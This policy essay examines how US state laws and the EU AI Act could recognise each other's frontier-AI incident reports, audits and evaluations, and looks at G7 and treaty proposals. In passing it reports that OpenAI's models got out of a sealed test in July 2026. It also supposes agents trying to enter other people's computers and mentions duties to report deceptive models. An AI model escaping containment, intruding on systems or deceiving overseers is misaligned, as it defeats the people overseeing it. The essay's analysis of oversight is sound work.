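SB 53's clause on incident reports shows how American legislators can write recognition into law. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that files a declaration with the office that it will use the designated document is then "deemed in compliance with this section to the extent that" it meets the federal requirements. If it fails to meet them, it violates Californian law.

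That last rule usefully allows a guidance document to qualify, even though guidance is not normally binding. Once a developer declares that it will follow the guidance, California's attorney general can sue if it doesn't, so a voluntary federal text gains legal force through state law.

New York and Illinois have similar clauses that differ in scope. New York's is in the bill published by the New York State Senate (2026). Illinois's is in the engrossed version of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly, so the final wording may differ.

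| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who designates the federal rule** | Office of Emergency Services, if it chooses | Office in the financial services department, if it chooses | Emergency management agency, which "shall designate" one or more |
| **What the federal rule must contain** | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting | The same, plus equivalent or stricter outside audits |
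| **What it can replace** | The section on incident reports | The duty to report incidents | Any part of the act that the federal rule matches |
| **Copy of each report to the state** | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
| **If the rule no longer qualifies** | The office "shall revoke" the designation | The office "shall revoke" the designation | The agency "shall issue updated guidance" |

None of the states appears to have designated a federal rule, and they have few to choose from. The June order and the White House accord contain no duty to report incidents. The Illinois clause requires the agency to designate at least one federal rule, but probably none meets its conditions. A law like the FRONTIER Act could provide one if Congress passed it without preempting the state laws.

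A state legislature could extend these clauses to the EU by changing "federal" to "federal or foreign", but the Code would not meet the equivalence test on every point. It sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting a death, but it lacks California's 24-hour warning when lives are in danger and its duty to report a deceptive model. California could recognise the Code for most reports and keep its own rules for those two cases, since the words "to the extent that" already allow partial compliance.

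New York may be able to accept reports written for the AI Office without a new statute. Its law lets the financial services department design the reporting procedure, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department could probably accept a copy of such a report if it contained the four facts that New York requires, such as the date and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer would save some paperwork but would still have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

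### One auditor for both sides

Even if neither government will accept the other's rules, both might trust the same auditor. This would be easier to arrange in Illinois than in the EU. The state's engrossed bill requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but not an American licence, so a qualified European firm could carry out audits under it from 2028.

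California is setting up a system for such audits but does not require frontier developers to use it. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the date for the first bill). SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models against state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

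An earlier version of SB 813 illustrates the detail involved, though the final law differs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis, describes a seven-member commission that would write two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would test whether a model complies with state law, and an advanced standard would test whether it goes well beyond that. The commission would also decide which auditors were qualified to apply the advanced standard and set procedures for suspending auditors who misreported their findings or had conflicts of interest. Under that version, failing to meet a standard could not by itself have created liability. The committee noted that California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI.

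Illinois makes large developers hire an auditor, and California will keep a list of auditors. A developer could choose one from the Californian list for its Illinois audit, and the AI Office could take that registration as some evidence of independence, though it would be poor evidence that the auditor knows European law. Under the committee's version, only audits against "applicable state law" or the commission's advanced standard count, so an audit against the AI Act would not.

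*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that audits in Illinois check whether companies comply with their own standards. The AI Office needs to know whether those standards are good enough, so the auditor would also have to assess that for Brussels. One team could examine the test records and interview staff once, then write a separate opinion for each authority. The developer would save on fieldwork but would still pay for the second assessment.

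Anthropic's proposed framework of June 2026, as described in the committee's analysis, comes closer to what the AI Office needs. An outside evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and say whether they disagreed with the developer's overall risk assessment. If an American law required such a review, the review would be directly relevant to Article 55.

Secrecy could still stop the evidence from reaching Europe. The engrossed Illinois bill lets a developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy or remove anything. The state receives only a redacted report. Unless the developer consented to more, the auditor could tell the AI Office little beyond what the public can read. A shared auditor also earns more from each client, so it has more to lose by upsetting one. The Illinois ban on tying fees to results only partly removes this concern.

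### What a treaty would add

A full mutual recognition agreement would make these voluntary concessions binding. It would list the European and American requirements it covered and name the authority on each side that approves auditors or laboratories. Each side would have to accept reports from the bodies the other had approved. A joint committee would settle disputes and add new subjects, and other clauses would protect trade secrets and let either side suspend its acceptance, as in the aviation agreement.

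On the European side, the Commission would ask the Council, where the member states' governments sit, for permission to negotiate an agreement. The Council would conclude it, normally by a qualified majority, after the European Parliament had consented. National parliaments would also have to ratify the agreement if it covered matters that the member states had kept for themselves, but they probably would not have to if it covered only the AI Act's requirements. Because agreements of this kind override ordinary EU legislation, this one could give American auditors a role in assessing general-purpose models, which Article 39 does not give them.

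The president has three ways to conclude an agreement on the American side:

- **A treaty** in the constitutional sense needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 67 if all 100 attend.
- **An agreement approved by statute** needs a majority in both houses of Congress, though in practice most laws need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.
- **An executive agreement** needs no vote, but it can commit federal agencies only to what existing law lets them do.

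The United States concluded the 1998 agreement on conformity assessment as an executive agreement, because its agencies already had approvals to offer. An executive agreement on frontier AI would achieve very little. The federal testing centre can promise to share test results, but it can't accept a European report in place of a federal requirement that doesn't exist. Congress would have to create the requirement first, and recognising European evidence would then be a small addition. The binding American duties are in state law, and the Constitution limits what states can agree with foreign powers.

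Academics have suggested that governments recognise each other's supervision of AI companies rather than each company's documents. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify whether a country's oversight of AI met agreed standards. Countries could then refuse imports that relied on AI from places without a certificate. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly assessed European inspectorates before relying on their factory inspections. Assessing oversight addresses the main difficulty, since a company's documents from California are only as credible as the authority that can check them. But a certificate for the whole United States would be hard to justify while most states have no frontier law, and a threat to block American AI would hurt Europe at least as much as the United States.

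### One safety file, from Sacramento to Brussels

A hypothetical company with revenue above $500 million has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell it in California and the EU. It has not signed the Code, so it relies on "alternative adequate means" in the EU. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports as common duties under the Californian, New York and EU rules, so the company tries to write them up once. The third column uses the Code as a guide to what the AI Office would probably expect.

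| Part of the file | California | EU | Who can see the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Accepted, once published | Add why the remaining risk is acceptable, and cover large-scale manipulation | AI Office; the public reads a redacted copy |
| Test results | Published summary is enough | Add the full results, and tests for the EU's wider list of risks | AI Office, except parts that US security law protects |
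| Risks from internal use | Accepted, normally every three months | Optional evidence | California's emergency office |
| Security | Practices for protecting unreleased weights | Add models on sale and the hardware that holds them | AI Office |
| Technical documentation | Not required | Add how the company trained and tested the model | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Guide for firms that build on the model | Basic facts, such as languages and intended uses | Add the model's capabilities and limits | Those firms |
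| Copyright and training data | Not required by SB 53 | Add a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Summary is public |
| Incident procedure | Accepted | Accepted, with the AI Office added as a recipient | Each authority, for its own reports |

The company first publishes its framework and a report on the new model for California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows the report to be part of a longer document, such as "a system card or model card", the technical description that developers often release with a model. The company then sends the EU the same documents with the European additions. The framework needs little rewriting, as METR's common draft showed. The copyright policy and technical documentation are new, but the company may already have some of the material on training data, because another Californian law requires developers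 of generative AI to publish documentation about it.

California lets the company black out passages to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. The company must normally describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the full text for five years. From these descriptions, European officials can see roughly what is missing and ask for it under the AI Act, which requires them to keep trade secrets confidential. They still might not get a test result that American security law protects, and the company might then be unable to show that it has dealt with the most serious risks.

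Keeping one master file also protects the company from contradicting itself. If it told the AI Office that its model gave real help to people making pathogens, and told Californians that the risk was negligible, the public statement could be "materially false or misleading" under SB 53. Two teams writing separate files could easily make that mistake.

A company that had signed the Code would have to do less for Europe and more for California. Its framework would already explain which risks it accepts, but California would require it to publish the framework itself, while the Code requires only a public summary, and only where necessary. The company would also have to send California its reports on internal use.

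### Would developers choose the easier rules?

Recognition can let companies choose the regime that requires least of them. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of OpenAI's letter by nomadsvagabonds, calls the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning the use of differences between rules to avoid the stricter ones. The charge fits the letter's federal option, which required less of developers than SB 53 does. It fits the European option less well, because the Code is stricter than SB 53 on most points. The danger in the European option was that signing the Code would count as complying with it.

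The risk is greater in the other direction. If the Commission accepted compliance with SB 53 as compliance with Article 55, a developer could save money by writing a modest framework for California and filing it in Brussels. Every competitor would then have a reason to do the same, and the European duties would remain law without being applied. Accepting Californian documents only as evidence avoids this, because the AI Office would still assess them against European requirements.

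Critics also fear that recognition will hide weak enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves California dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The AI Office has more power to check but has barely used it. Two authorities that look for violations independently will catch more of them than one. If Brussels relied on California, there would be no second check, and if each assumed that the other was looking, they might both miss every violation.

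The usual approach is to set minimum standards, and the state clauses do this by requiring federal rules to be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" their own. This test compares only the text of the rules, so a strict rule that nobody enforces would qualify in California and New York. Illinois also requires outside audits, which give at least some assurance about what companies do.

Spot checks deal with enforcement more directly. In the earlier example, a developer with revenue of $20 billion stood to gain $50 million by skipping a safeguard, and the maximum European fine was $600 million. If the AI Office accepted most of the company's Californian evidence but examined one safeguard in five, and found half of the faults there, the chance of a fine would be 10%. The expected fine would then be up to $60 million, more than the developer would gain by skipping the safeguard. Because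 there are so few frontier developers, the office should check part of every company's file instead of choosing one company in five. It would have to pick the parts without warning, or the companies would prepare only those.

An authority that recognises another's rules should also keep its own power to punish breaches. SB 53 does this by making a breach of the designated federal rule a breach of Californian law, and New York requires copies of the reports so that it stays informed. OpenAI's proposal would have been much safer with both conditions. A company could then have followed the Code in place of Californian law, but the attorney general could still have acted against it if it broke its commitments.

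Withdrawing recognition is a slower remedy. California's emergency office must revoke a designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, but none of the conditions concerns how well the federal government enforces the rule. A legislature that copied the clause for European rules could add an enforcement condition, for example that the AI Office had examined at least some developers' claims in the past year. Companies would have to keep their Californian procedures ready in case they lost their recognised status, which would reduce the saving from recognition.

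## Common tests, technical standards and incident reports

The AI Office could accept an American test result as evidence today, but it could not judge a score without knowing how the evaluators produced it. On 3 September 2026, for example, one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of puzzles. The EU and the US began working on common methods in 2022. Most of that work stopped after President Trump returned to office, and in autumn 2026 his administration declined a French proposal to take up testing and incident sharing in the G7.

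### What has to match

Suppose an American evaluator reports that a model completed 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The AI Office would first have to know which version the evaluator tested, because developers often keep training a model between testing and release. Developers can identify the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes, so that two authorities can check that they are discussing the same weights. The hash does not cover the filters and standing instructions that a developer puts around a model, so the evaluator has to record those separately.

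The harness and the tools have to match too. The harness determines what information the model receives and keeps at each step, and tools let it do more than write text. A model that can only write a command may fail a task that it would finish if it could run the command, read the error message and try again.

Evaluators also differ in elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out what a model can do. They can write better prompts, train the model on similar tasks, or simply let it try more often. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

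1 − 0.9^k,

which comes to 88% for 20 attempts. One laboratory could report 10% and another 88% for the same model and task, and both would be right. The EU's Code of Practice expects signatories to match the effort that realistic attackers would make. That is a sensible principle, though an evaluator in Washington and one in Brussels may have different attackers in mind.

An authority also needs to know how a model behaves with its safeguards on and off. For example, a model might help with 4% of requests about weapons with its filters on, and 70% with them off. The lower figure describes what ordinary customers can get from the developer's own service. The higher one matters if thieves copy the weights or somebody finds a way around the filters. Without the higher figure, the authority would badly underestimate the damage a theft could do. It also needs the lower one to judge whether the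 filters work.

Finally, the two sides may set different pass marks. If American evaluators start to worry at 50% and the AI Office at 15%, a model that scores 20% on the hacking tasks passes in the United States and fails in the European Union. The two sides can keep different pass marks as long as they exchange scores as well as verdicts, but they need to know how precise the scores are. With 50 tasks, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way (at the usual 95% level), so the model's true success rate could be above or below the AI Office's 15% mark.

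### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every company's model the same Standard harness, in which the model must rely on the notes it chooses to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

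| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two famous scores differ in effort as well as harness, since 62.7% comes from the maximum effort setting and 99.9% from the high one. The difference between the harnesses also ranges from about 36 to 80 points, so a regulator could not convert one kind of score into the other by adding a fixed number. Money is also a poor measure of how hard the evaluators tried, since the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098 and the one that scored 99.9% cost $18,817.

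OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports the effect of the same two settings, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

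People still compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and says TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. On that comparison, Astra scored almost 13 times as high as Sol. With the Standard harness for both, it scored 8 times as high, which is still a huge improvement. A regulator deciding whether a new model needs a fresh review would want the second figure, because the first also includes the effect of a better harness.

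ARC Prize keeps both scores because the Standard harness is better for comparing developers, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a paying customer can get out of the model. The Provider Adapter score is therefore more relevant to a regulator assessing a dangerous ability. ARC-AGI-3 measures puzzle solving, not danger, but if a test of hacking ability produced similar scores and the pass mark were 80%, the choice of harness alone would decide the result.

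ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the better harness preserves. A European laboratory could repeat the run if OpenAI gave it access, but it could not check the model's reasoning between moves either. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third setup, with a sandbox for running code, where the model wrote a maze solver and other small programs for the games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

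Two authorities can check whether their test harnesses produce different scores before they rely on each other's results. Each runs the same open-weight model through its own harness, much as chemical laboratories measure samples from the same bottle. If the American laboratory gets 42% and the European one 30%, something other than the model caused the difference. They should look for the cause instead of subtracting 12 points from every American score, because the gap may be different for the next model.

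### The Trade and Technology Council's roadmap

EU and US officials set out to build common methods in December 2022, when the Trade and Technology Council published a joint roadmap on evaluating trustworthy AI. They promised shared terms, cooperation in standards bodies, a common collection of metrics and test methods, and a way of tracking risks.

The European Union and the United States started with shared terms, publishing definitions of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and a longer, revised list in April 2024. This was worth doing, but two laboratories can agree on what "red-teaming" means (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) while one gives its red team two days and the other gives its team two months. The two sides do not seem to have published the collection of test methods or the risk tracker, which would have helped more with that problem.

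In April 2024, the AI Office and the US institute also announced a dialogue on benchmarks, risks and technical trends. Their experts met in Washington that July and discussed how to mark AI-generated content, public computing infrastructure, and AI for weather forecasting. The dialogue never got to the harder task of sharing tests of dangerous abilities, which none of these topics required.

The council does not seem to have held a ministerial meeting since that April, and there is no public record of the dialogue since President Trump's return. In June 2025, his administration renamed the US institute and changed its mandate. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, quotes the new mandate to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It is hard to see how the AI Office could have kept planning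 joint tests with an institute whose duties now included resisting laws like the EU's.

### The network and its joint exercises

Ten members launched a wider forum for the institutes, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the American institute had done earlier.

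For the first joint exercise, in time for the launch, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when it was meant to rely on a given text. The main lesson was that small differences in method could change the results. Three cooperating institutes had this trouble with a question-and-answer test, so regulators should expect more of it with agents, which take many steps and use tools.

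Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025. The participants tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. So did the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers, so people also checked the answers. A test done in English in the United States may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in Greek or Finnish.

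The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The institutes wanted to learn how to run such tests, not to rank the models. The published accounts of the second and third exercises list nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

In late 2024 the US and UK institutes went further by themselves, testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release and publishing joint reports on both. Each institute ran its own tests, including some on biology and hacking, and compared findings with the other. This is the closest thing to a shared transatlantic test result so far, though the two developers took part under voluntary agreements and the EU was not involved.

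### Who could do the testing now

CAISI, the American half of that partnership, is in poor condition. In April 2026, days after its new director arrived, the White House asked him to resign. He was a former Anthropic researcher. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the president's executive order. They also had it remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

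AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says that the next director left after a few months and that the head of CAISSI's parent institute now also runs the centre as acting director. It also says that Congress began asking in August why the public reports had stopped, and that by then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who was among those who had halted the publications.

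Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They may be right, and more money would help. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on one benchmark cost about $359,000, or 3.6% of CAISSI's yearly budget of $10 million. At that price, testing how a dozen dangerous abilities vary with harness and effort would use up the budget after a few models, although many tests are cheaper.

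For European regulators, the lack of published findings from CAISI is a bigger problem than its small budget. When CAISI published its findings, anyone could read how it had tested a model and criticise the method. Analysts quoted in the June article thought such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget and still publishes research. Like CAISSI, it depends on developers' consent. France's institute, INESIA, has no separate legal status and coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and Inria, a computer science research institute. The AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, but in 2025 it had little more than 125 staff for all its work, and it offered about €9 million in contracts for outside technical help with AI safety. According to Axios (2026),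 Henna Virkkunen says the EU is also working on a framework for testing models before release and giving trusted partners access to them.

The best-funded testers in Europe are outside the EU and have no legal powers over developers. The AI Office could use its own powers to obtain a model and hire British or French experts to examine it without CAISSI's help. The Office would still miss whatever American agencies learn from classified tests.

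### What the standards bodies cover

International standards could set how evaluators report tests, so that governments would not have to negotiate this separately with each partner. Existing standards mostly cover other subjects. The worldwide standards bodies ISO and IEC, for example, publish ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work. Auditors can certify that a developer's management meets this standard, but the certification does not cover the model itself.

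Another of their standards, ISO/IEC 17025, sets out what makes a testing laboratory competent, whether it tests drinking water or steel. It contains no AI tests, but it could help the AI Office decide which American laboratories keep proper records and calibrate their methods.

The European Commission asked the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025. Some of its work on accuracy and cybersecurity may be useful for frontier models, but the request did not cover the safety duties on general-purpose models. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, has published basic security requirements for AI that overlap with measures to protect model weights. The Code of Practice is not a formal standard, but it remains far more detailed than any of these on how to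 evaluate frontier models.

A standard that listed the actual test questions would soon be useless, because developers could train their models on them. A better standard would specify what evaluators must record (the six items above would be a start) and let them change the questions and keep them secret. Reaching political agreement on a standard may be harder than drafting it. The American centre's 2025 mandate, as Oduro quotes it, included ensuring "US dominance of international AI standards". Europeans could accept a standard written mostly by Americans if it made evaluators disclose their methods, but they would have good reason to refuse one that left out the risks only European law covers, such as large-scale manipulation.

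### Sending confidential results across the Atlantic

Full test results contain trade secrets and sometimes instructions that would help an attacker. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain under the Act. Its fifth paragraph lets them exchange such information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", provided the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. There seems to be no such arrangement with the United States for frontier AI.

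The term "regulatory authorities" may not cover CAISSI, which does not regulate anyone. The Commission could interpret the term broadly enough to include CAISSI, or it could start with New York's financial services department, which is clearly a regulator and will supervise frontier developers from January 2027.

US agencies also face limits on what they can share with the EU, because US law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to share such information with foreign governments in 2012, and in 2017 the agency agreed to send European medicines regulators complete inspection reports, including trade secrets. CAISI would probably need a similar power from Congress, unless the developer agreed to the disclosure.

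Getting the developer's agreement is the quickest way to share results without breaching either law. The developer can itself send the same results to CAISI and the AI Office without an arrangement between governments, but it cannot send results that the US government has classified.

For those, the AI Office could give American evaluators a set of secret tasks to run on the model in the United States, and the evaluators would return only the scores. As a check, they would run the same tasks on an open-weight model, which the AI Office could also test itself. If the two sets of scores for the open model agreed, the office would have some reason to trust the scores for the closed one. It would still have to trust that the evaluators had tested the right version of the closed model with the safeguards off.

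### Counting incidents in the same way

Incident reports are easier to share than test results, since a useful warning need not contain trade secrets, but they are no easier to compare. Suppose one developer monitors everything its agents do and finds 30 attempts to enter other people's computers, while another checks a tenth of its agents' activity and finds 5. If that tenth was typical, the second developer's agents made about 50 attempts, more than the first's, even though it reported fewer. Reports are therefore of little use for comparison unless they state what share of activity the company monitored. The EU and the United States also need a common rule for counting incidents, because one attack by hundreds of copies of a model could be counted as one incident or as hundreds.

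In February 2025, the OECD proposed a common format for AI incident reports, with 29 criteria. Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, it also publishes developers' voluntary reports on how they follow an international code of conduct. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 19 organisations took part in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 in the second, by October 2026. Readers can use these reports to compare companies' practices, but the reports describe how companies handle incidents rather than list the incidents themselves.

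When an agent breaks out of a test, a fast report matters more than a complete one. If OpenAI had told European laboratories within a day how its models got out of their sealed test in July 2026, those laboratories could have looked for the same hole in their own systems. A short warning to technical contacts could come first, and the full report could follow by each side's own deadline. The White House accord would not produce such a warning. CNA reports that the milestones its signatories accepted on 3 December include controls to stop models from entering systems "in unexpected ways", but those controls are internal.

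### France's proposal to the G7

France chairs the G7 in 2026 and tried to organise both testing and incident sharing there, with very little existing agreement to build on. When digital ministers met in Paris in May, they agreed that AI can present "certain risks" and that criminals and others can misuse it. Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026) reports that the French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, considered it a success that the Americans had accepted the need to discuss AI safety at all.

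The mood was warmer at the Evian summit in June, where President Macron asked for the countries' agencies to cooperate on security and cybersecurity as a first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said, "I think the consensus was we need something." In September, Canada's AI minister said that he too had talked to his counterparts about an AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

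At two ministerial meetings, in September and October, Le Hénanff sought commitments to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. She later told the French Senate that the United States would not join a statement with the other six countries, preferred its own approach, and asked them to wait for the results of its assessment. Politico Europe reported her account, which UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026) summarises. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the proposal was vaguely defined and could create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to bring government and industry together.

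France therefore published only a chair's summary on 20 October. According to 春夏冬, which relies on the Japanese government's translation, the summary calls for a "convergent" approach to sharing information on risks and incidents. It covers measures at every stage of development, including before release. It recommends using existing work, such as that of the institutes' network and the standards bodies, and mentions the high-level group as one option among several. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that the ministers agreed only to consider common methods for assessing risks.

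The American complaint about vagueness is partly fair, because the group has been described in two different ways. In the chair's summary, it would coordinate the G7's separate tracks on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, especially in an emergency. Le Hénanff said it would test models, which requires different people because a committee of senior officials can't evaluate a model. The complaint about bureaucracy is weaker, since four G7 groups already deal with parts of the subject and nobody coordinates them.

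A narrower plan did succeed that month. On 15 October, Japan's finance minister announced that finance ministers from the G7, which also includes the United States, had approved tabletop exercises in which officials rehearse their response to an AI-driven cyberattack, according to Reuters' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*. The plan was probably easier to accept because it had a defined task and did not require any company to hand over a model or a secret. France might do better with an equally specific request, such as asking each country to name one technical contact for urgent incident warnings.

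France intended to return to the talks in December, and no result was public by 4 December. It has little time left as chair of the G7, because the United States takes over in 2027. Le Hénanff said that France would meanwhile keep promoting the idea in Europe, with the help of INESIA and Inria.

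## International bodies and agreements that would bind both sides

France's G7 group would have shared tests and warnings without binding anyone. Other proposals would create duties that an outside body could check, but by December 2026 none had led to a binding agreement between the European Union and the United States. No government has adopted the academic designs, which include a penalty for countries that do not join. Political leaders and companies also made proposals in 2026, most of them without a penalty.

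### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, drew up the most detailed design. Their International AI Organization would certify governments' oversight of civilian AI and leave each government to deal with its own developers. It would work like this:

1. A group of states founds the organisation and agrees on minimum standards for supervising developers.
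2. Each member puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to companies.
3. The organisation audits the member's rules and how well the regulator enforces them. If both are good enough, it certifies the country.
4. Members ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chain.
5. Members can also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs for AI to those countries.
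6. After a transition period, a member may have to impose these bans to keep its own certificate.

Sanctions often fail because each country wants the others to bear the cost. If certification depends on imposing the bans, a country that doesn't impose them loses access to the members' markets.

Civil aviation already works much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits governments' oversight of aviation and publishes the results, but it does not ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can back up the audits by barring airlines from countries whose oversight falls short. In shipping, ports can turn away or detain ships from countries that fail a similar audit.

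Leaving inspections to national regulators also makes it easier to protect secrets. OpenAI would deal with American officials, whereas an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, might send foreign ones. However, the international organisation would rely mostly on governments for information about their own developers, and a government may be lenient with companies it is proud of.

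### When one country has most of the developers

Suppose a country would lose 4 by joining, through delays and less freedom to make its own rules, and 10 if it were excluded from the members' markets (the numbers are invented). It should join if it believes the members will carry out their threat to exclude it. That threat is easy to believe if the United States and the EU are both members and the country is small, because excluding it would barely affect the members.

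If the EU were a member and the United States were not, the United States would still lose 10 from the ban, but Europe might lose 30 because it relies so heavily on American models. American officials can work this out too, so they could reasonably stay out and wait for Europe to give in. Making the ban a condition of certification would not help much, because the members who wrote that condition could agree to suspend it.

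Chips give Europe little more leverage. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says that the United States, in partnership with its allies, has a "chokehold" on making the advanced chips that frontier AI needs. One of those allies is the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print these chips. But Europe also buys the finished chips, so withholding the machines would hurt Europe as well as the United States.

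Europe could threaten to ban public bodies from buying newly released models from uncertified countries. This would put less pressure on Washington than a ban on all goods that rely on uncertified AI, but Europe would be readier to carry it out. It would also be much easier to enforce, because importers would not have to find out whether an American carmaker's designers had used a chatbot. European companies could keep using the models they already had, so the ban would do Europe little harm at first and more as those models fell behind.

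If the United States were a founding member, the same concentration would become an advantage, because few countries could do without both American models and chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start the regime and use their trade policies to draw in other countries. This could plausibly bring in the others, but it gives the United States little reason to join beyond the safety it would gain.

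### An agency backed by control of chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions and relies on chips from the start. National regulators would require developers to report large training runs in advance, assess the risks and, later, perhaps obtain approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. The United States and its allies would also train frontier models together in a public-private project.

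Governments could apply the same penalty to companies by preventing a developer that refuses oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run. Auditors might check data centres by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be running unreported training. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. The main group of nuclear exporters controls goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But the scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge amounts of computing. If better methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips, or spread training over many small sites, withholding chips would no longer be enough.

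The penalty would again affect only the European side. A European country without certified rules would lose access to advanced chips, but it is hard to imagine anyone denying them to the United States, where Nvidia designs them. The joint project might do more for equality, because European governments would have a say in how developers build a model as well as how they sell it.

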